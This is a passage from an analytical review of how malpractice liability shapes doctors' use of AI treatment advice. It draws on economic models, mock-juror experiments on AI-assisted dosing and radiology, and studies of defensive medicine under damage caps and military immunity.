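With the same 95 per cent accurate system, and with L and M both equal to 3b, a doctor who sees a recommendation of the higher dose will accept it, because her belief of 0.68 is above the threshold. But she can decide beforehand not to consult the system. If she gives all 1,000 patients the usual dose, 900 get the right treatment and she faces no liability, so her payoff is 900b. If she consults the system and follows it, 950 get the right treatment, but 45 get a mistaken overdose, and each overdose reduces her payoff by 3b. Her payoff is then 950b − 135b = 815b, so she does better by not consulting it.

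Consulting this system is worthwhile for her only if L is below about 1.1b, whatever the value of M. A penalty for ignoring advice can make her follow the system once she has consulted it, but it gives her no reason to consult it. If she never consults it, she isn't strictly suppressing its advice, but the effect on patients who need the higher dose is the same.

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, suggest that doctors who expect to be held responsible however they use an AI system may disregard it altogether. They interviewed ten doctors about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses, and avoided mentioning legal risk in their questions to avoid steering the answers. The doctors said relying on their own clinical judgement was still the best way to protect patients and limit the risk to themselves. They were unsure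 how AI would affect their other legal precautions, such as how they document care. They also worried that they or their colleagues might defer to the system in a busy hospital. Ten interviews about an imaginary system are not enough to estimate how many doctors would stop using a real one.

### Dai and Singh's model of the choice to consult

Dai and Singh analyse the decision to consult AI in more detail. The doctor in their analysis cares about the patient, revenue and liability. The insurer may pay her for using AI. Using it also has a downside for the patient, such as a privacy concern, discomfort with AI or higher premiums. The unconventional treatment may bring the doctor extra revenue, since American payment rules often set higher fees for higher doses.

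Without AI or extra revenue, the doctor in Dai and Singh's model has the same threshold as in the small model with M at zero. If the unconventional treatment brings her extra revenue R, the threshold falls to (b + L − R) / (2b + L), which is one half when R is half of L. Some liability can therefore improve treatment by offsetting the temptation to prescribe whatever pays more. Dai and Singh point out that, without AI, the right amount of liability would lead doctors to choose what is best for the patient.

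The table shows the doctor's liability under two legal schemes if the patient comes to harm. Under the prevailing scheme, the usual treatment remains the standard of care and the AI system's advice serves as evidence. Under the "emerging" scheme, the advice itself becomes the standard of care.

| AI system's advice | Doctor's choice | Prevailing scheme | Emerging scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Usual | Not liable | Not liable |
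| Usual treatment | Unconventional | Liable, with a higher expected cost than without AI | Liable |
| Unconventional treatment | Usual | Not liable | Liable |
| Unconventional treatment | Unconventional | Liable, with a lower expected cost than without AI | Not liable |

Under the prevailing liability scheme, a doctor's expected costs depend on whether they follow the software's advice, because a patient is more willing to sue a doctor who went against it and less willing to sue one whose decision it supported.

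In Dai and Singh's model, a doctor sometimes consults AI after she has made up her mind, when it adds least. If she cared only about the patient, she would consult it when she was uncertain and then follow its advice. Dai told Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* that doctors would overuse AI "when they expect it to agree with their assessment". The article attributes this largely to fear of liability, but in the model the doctor seeks advice she doesn't intend to use only if she is paid for it and values the payment more than the patient's cost. Liability limits this practice. The less certain she is that an unconventional treatment is right, the greater the risk that the system will contradict her and that the patient will be harmed, so at some point the payment is no longer worth it.

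In the model, overuse can also occur without any payment. A doctor who is fairly sure that the unconventional treatment is right may consult AI because its agreement would help her in court. She follows its advice, but she was already confident enough that the patient's interests did not require her to consult it.

**Avoiding AI where it could help most.** A doctor who leans towards the usual treatment but is not certain may prescribe it without consulting the AI system, because the system may recommend the unconventional treatment and following that recommendation would expose her to liability. In the model, this happens when the extra revenue from unconventional treatment is low. It can happen without any payment for using AI, and a large enough payment would persuade her to consult the system.

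An example with both kinds of payment set to zero shows the effect of liability alone. Suppose the system is 95 per cent accurate, its use costs the patient 2 per cent of b, L is three times b, and agreement from the system reduces L by a fifth. Dai and Singh's formulas then give these results:

- A doctor who cares only about the patient consults the system when she puts the chance that the usual treatment is right between 7 and 93 per cent.
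- A doctor who also fears liability consults it when she puts that chance between 2 and 83 per cent.

The patient with a 10 per cent chance of needing the higher dose falls outside the second doctor's range, because the usual dose is 90 per cent likely to be right for that patient. Liability makes this doctor more willing to ask for support when she already wants to depart from custom, but less willing when the answer might lead her to depart from it.

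When the unconventional treatment pays very well, the doctor may prescribe it without consulting the AI, because the system might recommend the usual one.

Dai and Singh find that as an AI system becomes more accurate, a doctor can end up consulting it for fewer of the patients for whom she is almost sure the unconventional treatment is right. She plans to prescribe that treatment whatever the system advises, and consults the system only for the payment. If the patient is then harmed, a more accurate system is more likely to have advised the usual treatment, which makes her legal position worse. Under the prevailing scheme, she consults the system less only when the payment exceeds the patient's cost by a modest amount. If the payment is larger, she consults AI for everyone.

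This result is a good reason not to judge an AI system by how often doctors use it. It is only weak evidence that better systems will lead to more suppression, because these patients get the same treatment whether or not the doctor consults AI, and are spared the cost when she does not. Better accuracy instead leads a doctor who leans towards the usual treatment to consult AI more often. In the example without payments, raising accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent moves the upper limit of her range from 83 to 95 per cent, so she now consults the system for the patient with a 10 per cent chance of needing the higher dose.

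The way insurers pay for AI has some effect on when doctors consult it. In the model, the insurer prefers to pay only when the doctor follows the advice. If she ignores it, the patient has to pay, and because she cares about the patient, she consults AI less often when she has already decided. This rule does not help a doctor who avoids AI because she fears an unconventional recommendation. She would have followed the advice, so the payment would have been the same with or without the rule.

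Under the emerging scheme, the doctor is not liable for following the system even when it was wrong, so she no longer has a legal reason to prescribe the usual treatment without consulting it. This improvement comes from removing L. The new penalty for rejecting advice would not produce it alone. In the earlier example, the doctor avoided the system despite a large M because she still faced L if she followed a mistaken recommendation.

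It also encourages doctors to consult AI for patients who do not need it, and doctors may still skip AI when the unconventional treatment is very profitable. Dai and Singh conclude that neither scheme is better for every patient. Their results are theoretical and assume that the prevailing law fully protects doctors who give the usual treatment and holds them liable whenever an unconventional one fails. Actual courts are less predictable on both points.

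### When the developer responds to liability

So far, the system's accuracy has not depended on the law. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) let the company that builds the system respond to doctors' fear of liability. Their model covers discrimination law but not malpractice. A 2024 federal rule bars health providers that receive federal money from using clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate by race, sex, age or certain other traits. They represent the rule as a cost to a doctor who follows mistaken advice for a disadvantaged patient from a system that is less accurate for that patient's group. This is a modelling choice, since a difference in accuracy does not necessarily violate the rule.

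If the system's accuracy is fixed, more liability always leads the doctor to use it for fewer disadvantaged patients. Whenever she consults it, she follows its advice. Under the model's assumptions, the payment for using AI is too small to justify consulting the system and then ignoring the answer. Liability therefore acts only by reducing how often she consults it.

The company earns a fee each time a doctor uses the system, so it loses money when doctors avoid using it. As liability rises, the company invests more in accuracy for disadvantaged patients and eventually switches to a system that is equally accurate for everyone, which removes this form of liability in the model. For some combinations of costs and fees, the doctor's use of AI for disadvantaged patients therefore falls and then rises as liability increases.

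In one of their numerical examples, the right treatment is worth 2 units. Their formulas show that with no liability, the doctor uses AI for 37.9 per cent of disadvantaged patients. That share falls slightly, to 37.8 per cent, as liability rises to about 0.09 units, then climbs to 38.7 per cent just before liability reaches about 0.37. At that point the company switches to equal accuracy, and the share jumps to 57 per cent. The example shows that the reversal can occur, but the numbers are not estimates of how real doctors or companies behave.

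Using AI more often is not always better for patients. For some parameter values, the doctor uses AI for disadvantaged patients too often when liability is low, too rarely when it is moderate, and too often again when it is high. The overuse returns because the doctor is still paid for using AI after better design has reduced or removed the liability. Without this payment, the doctor would have no reason to use AI more than the patient's interest required.

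Malpractice pressure could also prompt developers to make their systems more accurate, which would help doctors accept good unconventional advice. But a company could reassure doctors by having its system recommend unconventional treatment less often. Doctors might then use the system more and reject its advice less, while patients who needed unconventional treatment would be no better off.

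## How mock jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

The custom rule favours a doctor who gives the usual treatment, whatever the software advised, but jurors may not. Researchers have tested this by describing an injured patient to members of the public and asking them to judge the doctor. In the ovarian cancer case, participants did not clearly blame doctors more for accepting an unconventional dose than for refusing it.

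### The ovarian cancer case, four times over

Tobia and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of the story, in which the AI system recommended the usual dose or the higher one and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame. About a third of those who completed the experiment failed questions that checked whether they had understood the story, but excluding them did not change the pattern of results.

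Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and German doctors. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| AI advice and doctor's choice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised usual dose; doctor accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Advised higher dose; doctor accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
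| Advised higher dose; doctor rejected it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Advised usual dose; doctor rejected it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Participants analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

In the 2020 sample, doctors who followed the AI system's advice scored 1.22 points higher on average than doctors who rejected it. Doctors who gave the usual dose scored 0.68 points higher than doctors who gave the higher, unconventional one. When the system recommends the unconventional dose, a doctor can have only one of these advantages. The advantage for following the advice was larger, so doctors who accepted the unconventional dose scored 0.54 points higher than doctors who refused it.

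Most jurors seem to have weighed both the software's advice and usual practice. Ratings of a doctor who had to choose between the two formed a single cluster, and 77 per cent of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint. If jurors had split into two camps, each favouring one factor, the averages could have been the same, but that doctor's ratings would have clustered at the top and bottom of the scale.

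Under the custom rule, the doctor who refused the higher dose should have been protected because she gave the customary treatment, but participants rated her slightly below the doctor who followed mistaken advice, by about a third of a standard deviation. Her average of 4.55 was still above the middle of the scale, so participants did not, on the whole, judge her unreasonable.

Participants also judged whether most doctors would have made the same decision, and their answers followed the same pattern. They apparently took the AI system's recommendation as a sign of what doctors commonly do. Tobia and colleagues infer that their results could hold even in states that judge doctors by customary practice. At a real trial, though, an expert would tell the jury what most oncologists prescribe.

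The four versions ranked in the same order in the second American sample, but the differences were much smaller. The advantage of following the software fell from 1.22 points to 0.42, and the gap between accepting and refusing the unconventional dose fell to 0.13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The question was worded a little differently in the second study, so the drop does not prove that public opinion had changed.

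Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and refusing unconventional advice as equivalent, based on a test that treated any difference below half a standard deviation as equivalence. That threshold is about 0.8 of a point, more than the gap between the best and worst ratings in the same sample. The confidence interval, which is more informative, runs from 0.14 points in favour of refusing the dose to 0.41 in favour of accepting it. A large penalty for doctors who follow unconventional advice is therefore unlikely.

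The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The doctors knew far more than any jury about how doctors prescribe, yet they rated accepting the unconventional dose as highly as accepting the usual one. Only 248 doctors took part, split across four versions, and all came from university hospitals. Tacconelli and colleagues caution that they may lack the specialist and courtroom experience of court-appointed experts. German laypeople were the only group to rate refusing the higher dose above accepting it, but the 0.14-point difference was not statistically significant.

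### When the software saw what the radiologist missed

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, most of them at Brown University, published an experiment with 1,334 adults in the journal *NEJM AI*. About half the participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the rest read about one who missed a lung cancer. Each participant saw one of five versions of the case and was asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, yes or no. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the share who sided with the patient.

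| What participants learned about AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and misses a problem in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI system had found a problem that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was higher than when there was no AI, by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and about 14 in the cancer case. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. When the AI had missed the problem too, the share was not statistically significantly lower than when there was no AI.

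An older experiment suggests the opposite on that last point. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, asked 154 undergraduates and 166 medical students to judge doctors whose patients had bad outcomes. Participants found less fault with doctors who agreed with a computerised decision aid, or who followed it against their own opinion. They blamed doctors who defied the aid about as much as doctors who had no aid. Both experiments give a doctor who has already seen the advice a reason to follow it, but they differ on whether she should want to see it. The ovarian cancer experiments cannot settle this because every version included an AI system.

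Disclosing error rates helped the radiologist. When participants learned that half of the software's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points in the brain bleed case and by under six in the cancer case. Bernstein thinks that people treat AI as "magic" until someone shows them its mistakes. The results fit that explanation, but the more lenient jurors were not necessarily better judges, because a flag that is right half the time is still a strong reason to look again for a brain bleed.

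Radiologists who use such software have a far lower opinion of it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who worked with a tool that flags brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression, and only 12 found its rate of false alarms acceptable. When a juror thinks a radiologist ignored a warning, the radiologist may have taken it for another false alarm. The American Medical Association wants laws requiring developers to disclose performance data, which defence lawyers could then present to a jury.

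### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

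In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI system's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 52.9 per cent did when the radiologist read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3 per cent who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist missed a bleed without AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty, although the two experiments used different samples.

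The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so participants rewarded the appearance of care rather than a better result. The radiologist who read twice spent more effort and also formed an opinion before the software could influence it, and the experiment does not show which of these participants valued. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading twice takes longer and that each practice will have to weigh the extra time against the legal risk.

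### Why a flag on a scan differs from a fivefold dose

Bettelheim opens his November 2026 article by warning that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The radiology experiments support that warning for radiologists who dismiss a correct flag. They are much weaker evidence about unconventional advice, because a radiologist who accepts a flag only has to look again or order a follow-up test, as radiologists ordinarily do when in doubt.

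Dismissing a flag therefore resembles the fourth ovarian cancer version, in which the software recommended the usual dose and the doctor gave something else. Every sample rated that doctor lowest. The results of the two lines of research are consistent for conventional advice, but only the ovarian cancer experiments also tested unconventional advice.

If a system flagged a bleed too faint for most radiologists to see, the diagnosis would be unconventional, but the next step would still be an ordinary scan. The case would be closer to the fivefold dose if a doctor began a risky treatment based on the flag alone. Bernstein's team did not test a case like that, or one in which a radiologist accepted a false alarm and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment. In terms of the earlier model, their experiments provide evidence about M, the penalty for rejecting advice, but not about L, the penalty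 for unconventional treatment that fails.

In the ovarian cancer experiments, jurors rated the doctor who wrongly accepted the higher dose, and so faces L, about the same as the doctor who wrongly refused it, and so faces M. If these ratings alone determined L and M, a doctor would follow unconventional advice whenever she thought it more likely right than wrong, and liability would not suppress it. But L and M also depend on how often patients sue and how much they win. A patient who received five times the usual dose may find a lawyer more easily than one who received the usual dose.

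Fear of jurors mainly encourages radiologists to agree with the software. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that contradicting the software now carries too much legal risk for radiologists, which gives them a reason to go along with it. Patients then undergo extra tests, which cause anxiety and discomfort. Such testing is positive defensive medicine, which wastes money and can harm patients but does not deprive them of good advice.

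### From a short story to a courtroom

Participants in these experiments read a brief description on their own and heard no witnesses. Expert testimony could change the ovarian cancer result more than the radiology one. Laypeople may not realise how alarming a fivefold dose looks to an oncologist, and the patient's expert would explain this to them. The doctor's expert would defend the software. Tobia and colleagues leave open whether jurors would tend to believe the expert who favours AI.

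Many cases would also end before reaching a jury. An American judge can decide a claim without a trial if no reasonable juror could find for the patient. A doctor who rejected the AI system's advice and gave a dose that everyone accepts as standard has a good chance of winning at that stage, while a doctor who gave five times as much does not. The first doctor could therefore face much less legal risk than the second, even if jurors would have rated them equally. This is a serious gap in Tobia and colleagues' argument that malpractice law is unlikely to undermine the use of AI. Their results are relevant to a doctor's risk only when a case can reach a jury, or when the two sides negotiate a settlement on the assumption that it might.

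An older experiment came much closer to a real trial. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, sent a filmed malpractice trial to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service. The doctor had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis. In some versions he used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results, and either followed or rejected it.

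Whether jurors found that the doctor had met the standard of care depended on whether his decision suited the symptoms, not on whether he used the aid. Among jurors who found him liable, those who saw him defy the aid wanted a harsher punishment. An earlier conference summary, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), reported more verdicts against a doctor who ignored a high score, but the abstract of the published article does not include that result. A full trial may have given jurors enough other evidence to make the aid less important. They may also have been less impressed by a points score than people now are by AI. Because the score gave conventional advice, the experiment does not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed unconventional advice.

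In the filmed trial, 249 of the 655 jurors who gave usable answers (38 per cent) thought the doctor had fallen below the standard of care, compared with 56 and 65 per cent in the two radiology stories without AI. Doctors also win most real malpractice trials. These cases differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the radiology percentages clearly don't predict a doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit. The differences between versions of the same story are more useful.

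Deliberation could shrink or widen those differences. Jurors who discuss a case may notice that the software's advice is weak evidence of what a careful doctor would have done. But the side with more support at the start usually prevails, so a modest shift in individual opinion can produce a larger shift in verdicts.

All of the AI experiments also begin with an injured patient, so they measure how jurors assign blame after harm, but not how likely each choice was to cause it. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both ovarian cancer studies, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that doctors who strongly believe the AI system is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm.

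### What doctors think jurors will do

A doctor acts on what she expects jurors to think, and she has probably never read these experiments. In Pezzo and Pezzo's study, medical students accurately predicted the undergraduates' judgments, though their own were less harsh. This is some evidence that doctors can guess how laypeople react to a decision aid, but the students had not yet practised, and the study predates modern AI by many years.

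Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, worried about legal trouble when their decisions differed from the software's recommendations. One also expected a psychiatrist who trusted the software to be blamed if the patient then died by suicide. For a doctor who sees danger in both choices, fear of liability does not clearly favour following or rejecting the advice.

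Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the company that sold the AI system, the hospital that adopted it or the regulators. Outside medicine, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that when mock jurors learned that an AI system could not legally be at fault, they often shifted its share of the blame to the person who had used it or to the victim. A doctor who expects most of the blame whatever she does has a reason to avoid the software, but she has a legal reason to reject its unconventional advice only if she believes jurors will forgive the usual treatment more readily, which jurors in the American samples did not do.

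## How doctors respond to more or less malpractice pressure

Jurors' views affect patients only if doctors change their treatment for fear of a lawsuit. Researchers have studied that response for decades in care without AI. Malpractice pressure seems to change what doctors do, usually by a few per cent, but it makes them do more in some situations and less in others.

### What doctors report

Surveys give the highest estimates of defensive medicine. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 889 specialists, and 60 per cent said they practised it. Forty per cent regarded every patient as a potential lawsuit, although only a quarter had ever faced one. *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims* (2023) surveyed 1,797 Egyptian doctors, and 85 per cent admitted ordering unnecessary tests.

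These are percentages of doctors, so a doctor who orders one defensive scan a year counts as much as one who orders one every day. Estimates of how much care is defensive are much lower. The clinical review *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate that purely defensive care accounts for 2.9 per cent of hospital inpatient costs and partly defensive care for another 10.1 per cent. Estimates of the total cost to the United States range from $46 billion to $300 billion a year.

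Much of that range comes from care that doctors order for several reasons at once. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* lists reasons other than liability to order a test: the doctor earns money from it, the patient wants it and insurance covers it, local colleagues all order it, or the doctor likes to be thorough. A doctor who truthfully calls a scan defensive might still order it without the threat of lawsuits. A causal study measures only the care that disappears when legal pressure falls, so its figure is usually lower than doctors' own estimates.

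Causal studies can also underestimate the figure. Most examine legal reforms that remove only part of the liability pressure, while doctors answering a survey are thinking of all of it. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that surveys miss defensive habits that doctors no longer recognise as defensive.

*Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* uses five questions to measure doctors' fear of malpractice claims and compares their answers with their patients' bills under Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers older Americans. Patients of more fearful doctors had higher bills, but those doctors may also be more cautious people who would order more tests even without malpractice pressure.

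In a Belgian experiment, *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, doctors saw videos of patients who described the same symptoms and concerns in either a critical or an uncritical way. Treatment beyond what expert panels considered acceptable was about 11 percentage points more common when the patient was critical. The effect faded once the researchers accounted for how much legal risk the doctors perceived.

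A patient's manner may therefore frighten a doctor more than state law does. Schneider's *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps* reports on an American study that reached a similar conclusion. If changes in the law barely affect doctors' fears, studies of those changes will understate how strongly doctors respond to fear.

### Damage caps and elderly patients

A *natural experiment* is a change, such as a new state law, that affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome studied. American malpractice law has produced many such experiments. In the 1980s and again in the 2000s, groups of states adopted *damage caps*, which limit the money a successful plaintiff can receive, often only for pain and suffering.

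*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. It compared states that had passed "direct" reforms, such as caps on damages or the abolition of punitive damages, with states that had not. The reforms reduced medical spending by 5 to 9 per cent without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

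From 1984 to 1990, hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by 23.8 per cent in states without direct malpractice reforms and by 16.6 per cent in states that adopted them between 1985 and 1987, according to unadjusted figures in Kessler's *The Medical Liability System*. The share of patients who died within a year fell by 4.5 percentage points in the states without reforms and by 4.2 points in the states with them. Kessler and McClellan calculated that the extra care in states with higher legal pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

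The researchers also checked whether other differences between states could explain the savings. Some states had shortened the time patients have to sue, which should hardly affect the care of elderly heart patients because their injuries are apparent at once. Those laws made no difference to spending, as one would expect if the caps and similar reforms had caused the savings.

Later work has weakened this result. In *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, Paik, Black and Hyman (2017) studied the nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Medicare's spending on hospital care did not change significantly, but its spending on doctors' services rose by about 4 per cent. Medicare sets its own prices, so the rise mainly reflects more services per patient. When they measured legal pressure by the number of paid claims against doctors from 1992 to 2012, they again found that less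 pressure was associated with more spending on doctors' services.

Paik and his co-authors also re-examined the caps of the 1980s. According to the Cato Institute brief, they found a fall in spending close to Kessler and McClellan's when they used similar statistical controls, but it shrank to near zero when they added more controls. Hospital spending in that decade is hard to interpret because Medicare had only recently introduced its rules for pricing hospital care. *Defensive healthcare practice* reports that a systematic review of tort reform found lower health spending in about half of the studies and no significant effect in the rest.

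Caps may be a weak test because insurance usually covers the damages. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, note that insurers also set premiums by specialty and area, regardless of the doctor's own record. Insurance does not cover other losses, such as harm to a doctor's reputation, since any payment made on her behalf goes into a national data bank that hospitals can search. A cap reduces these losses only if it leads to fewer lawsuits, for instance by making cases less profitable for patients' lawyers.

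### Two reforms with opposite effects on births

Currie and MacLeod studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when 25 states changed the relevant laws. They compared damage caps with reforms of the "deep pockets" rule. Under that rule, a patient injured by several defendants can collect the whole award from the richest of them, typically a hospital, even if that defendant was only slightly at fault. Reforms of the rule allowed this only when that defendant bore at least half the blame.

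| Outcome | After a cap on damages for pain and suffering | After reform of the deep pockets rule |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | About 5% more | About 7% fewer |
| Complications that care at delivery might prevent | 6% more | 13% fewer |
| Complications that the doctor could not prevent, such as breech birth | No effect | No effect |
| Babies with low Apgar scores (a measure of health at birth) | No effect | No effect |

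Caesareans became more common under caps on damages. Many people had expected the opposite, because they thought doctors operated to avoid blame for a difficult natural birth. Currie and MacLeod explain the increase with a model in which either choice can go wrong and lead to a claim. In their model, more liability makes doctors operate less if errors are more likely with the operation than without it, and operate more if the reverse is true.

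Suppose that in a borderline case, a caesarean leads to an error in 3 births out of 1,000 and a natural delivery in 2, and that each error costs the doctor 100 units. The expected legal cost is 0.3 units for the caesarean and 0.2 for the natural delivery. If a cap cuts the cost of an error to 60 units, those figures fall to 0.18 and 0.12, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. A doctor who has other reasons to operate is then more likely to do so. Doctors did have such reasons, because fees for caesareans were about double those for natural deliveries and the operation could take less of their time.

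The timing of the effects makes it more likely that the laws caused them. A new cap generally applies only to later injuries, so doctors have no reason to act before it takes effect, and Currie and MacLeod found no sign that they did. But when a court strikes down a cap, doctors can face full liability for births that happened while the cap was in force. Caesareans fell in the year before courts overturned caps, which suggests that some doctors expected the rulings.

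The evidence on the deep pockets rule is stronger than the evidence on caps. The estimated effect of caps on preventable complications became less certain when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Their explanation of the deep pockets result assumes that the reform raises the pressure on doctors by making each doctor's liability depend more on her own mistakes and less on the hospital's. Other economists have shown that such a reform can strengthen or weaken the incentive to take care. The fall in caesareans fits the assumption but does not independently establish it.

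### Patients who could not sue

Caps reduce liability, but some patients in the US military health system could not sue for malpractice at all, depending on who they were and where they were treated. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this to study how doctors treat patients who cannot sue.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
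| On active duty | Could not sue | Could sue |
| Family member or retiree | Could sue | Could sue |

A simple comparison between military and civilian hospitals would mix the effect of immunity with every other difference between them. Frakes and Gruber therefore used the other patients to measure those differences. If care at military hospitals cost 8 per cent less for active-duty patients but only 3 per cent less for families and retirees, the remaining 5 points would be the estimated effect of immunity. (The 8 and 3 are invented for illustration.)

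Sicker patients may choose one kind of hospital over another. Frakes and Gruber addressed this by studying places where the military closed a base hospital. The closures sent many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they gained the right to sue. Their families also switched hospitals, but they could sue both before and after the change.

According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the records covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, and both methods produced about the same results. Immunity lowered inpatient spending by about 5 per cent and diagnostic testing by 22 per cent. Frakes and Gruber found no harm in death rates, hospital readmissions or the other measures they checked, although they do not regard that as conclusive.

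This study is the clearest test of the group because it compares some liability with none and does not depend on how seriously doctors take a cap. Frakes and Gruber still call the evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to receive a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests, and active-duty patients are healthier than most. Doctors on a base also treat families and retirees, who can sue. If those doctors are also more cautious with active-duty patients as a result, the true effect of liability is larger than 5 per cent.

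In a companion study of births in the same system, Frakes and Gruber found that immunity increased the use of caesareans. This agrees with Currie and MacLeod's finding on damages caps, but it is harder to explain by fees, because salaried doctors earn no more for operating. They may still have operated to save time.

In both military studies, removing liability moved doctors towards the choice that liability had discouraged. A doctor who omits a scan may be sued over a missed cancer, while one who orders an unnecessary scan is rarely sued over it, so removing liability reduces scans. A surgeon can injure the mother or baby during a caesarean, and in borderline cases the legal risk from such an injury seems to outweigh the legal risk of waiting, so removing liability increases caesareans.

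### Treatments that doctors avoid

Doctors who refuse an unusual treatment for fear of a lawsuit are practising negative defensive medicine, which surveys again suggest is common. In the Egyptian survey, 89.6 per cent of doctors said they avoided high-risk procedures and 87.8 per cent high-risk patients. Their overall defensiveness was associated about as strongly with physical violence at work as with past malpractice claims, so fear of being sued is probably only part of the reason.

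If American doctors avoid risky procedures for legal reasons, they should perform more of them after their state caps damages. The rise in caesareans fits that prediction. The rise in Medicare spending on doctors' services might fit it too, but Paik and his co-authors did not examine which services increased.

Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black used records of individual Medicare patients to study the caps on malpractice damages of the 2000s. After the caps, rates of catheterisation, stenting and bypass surgery did not rise and probably fell, while use of the main imaging tests increased. They found no sign of an effect on deaths. If doctors had been ordering scans to protect themselves and avoiding invasive procedures out of fear, one would expect the reverse. The rise in imaging also conflicts with the fall in testing among military patients who could not sue. The difference may arise because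 a cap leaves in place most of the burdens that insurance doesn't cover, whereas immunity removes the lawsuit altogether, but that would explain only why testing did not fall, not why it rose.

The rise in caesareans is weak evidence that fear of being sued deprives patients of good treatment. After caps on damages increased the number of operations, babies were no healthier and preventable complications rose. Liability seems to have been limiting operations that were mostly unnecessary. In terms of Dai and Singh's model, it was offsetting the doctor's other rewards for choosing the procedure.

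Studies of new drugs or *off-label* prescribing, the use of an approved drug in a way regulators have not approved, would come closer to answering the question. The 75-milligram dose of bevacizumab would be off-label. Hospital spending totals don't show whether an oncologist considered such a dose and decided against it. Birth records show which procedure a doctor used, but caesarean and natural delivery are both customary, so neither choice exposes the doctor to liability merely for being unusual.

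### Liability and the invention of medical devices

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with less patenting of medical devices. The effect was strongest in the fields of medicine where malpractice claims were most common. Parchomovsky and Stein had argued that malpractice law discourages medical innovation by penalising departures from custom. If that were its main effect, limiting liability should have led to more patenting.

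A plausible explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that makes injuries less likely, such as better monitors or safer surgical tools. When a state limits their liability, they have less reason to buy it, and manufacturers have less reason to develop it. Liability can therefore encourage inventions that make customary care safer while discouraging those that involve departing from it.

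Galasso and Luo found no apparent effect on patents of the highest or lowest quality, so the lost inventions were probably useful improvements of moderate importance. Patents also measure invention rather than use, and a doctor may refuse to use what someone else has invented. An AI system that catches bleeds doctors miss resembles a safer surgical tool, and malpractice pressure may well increase demand for it. The finding is much less reassuring for the developer of a system that recommends five times the usual dose.

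### A smaller penalty for the same conduct

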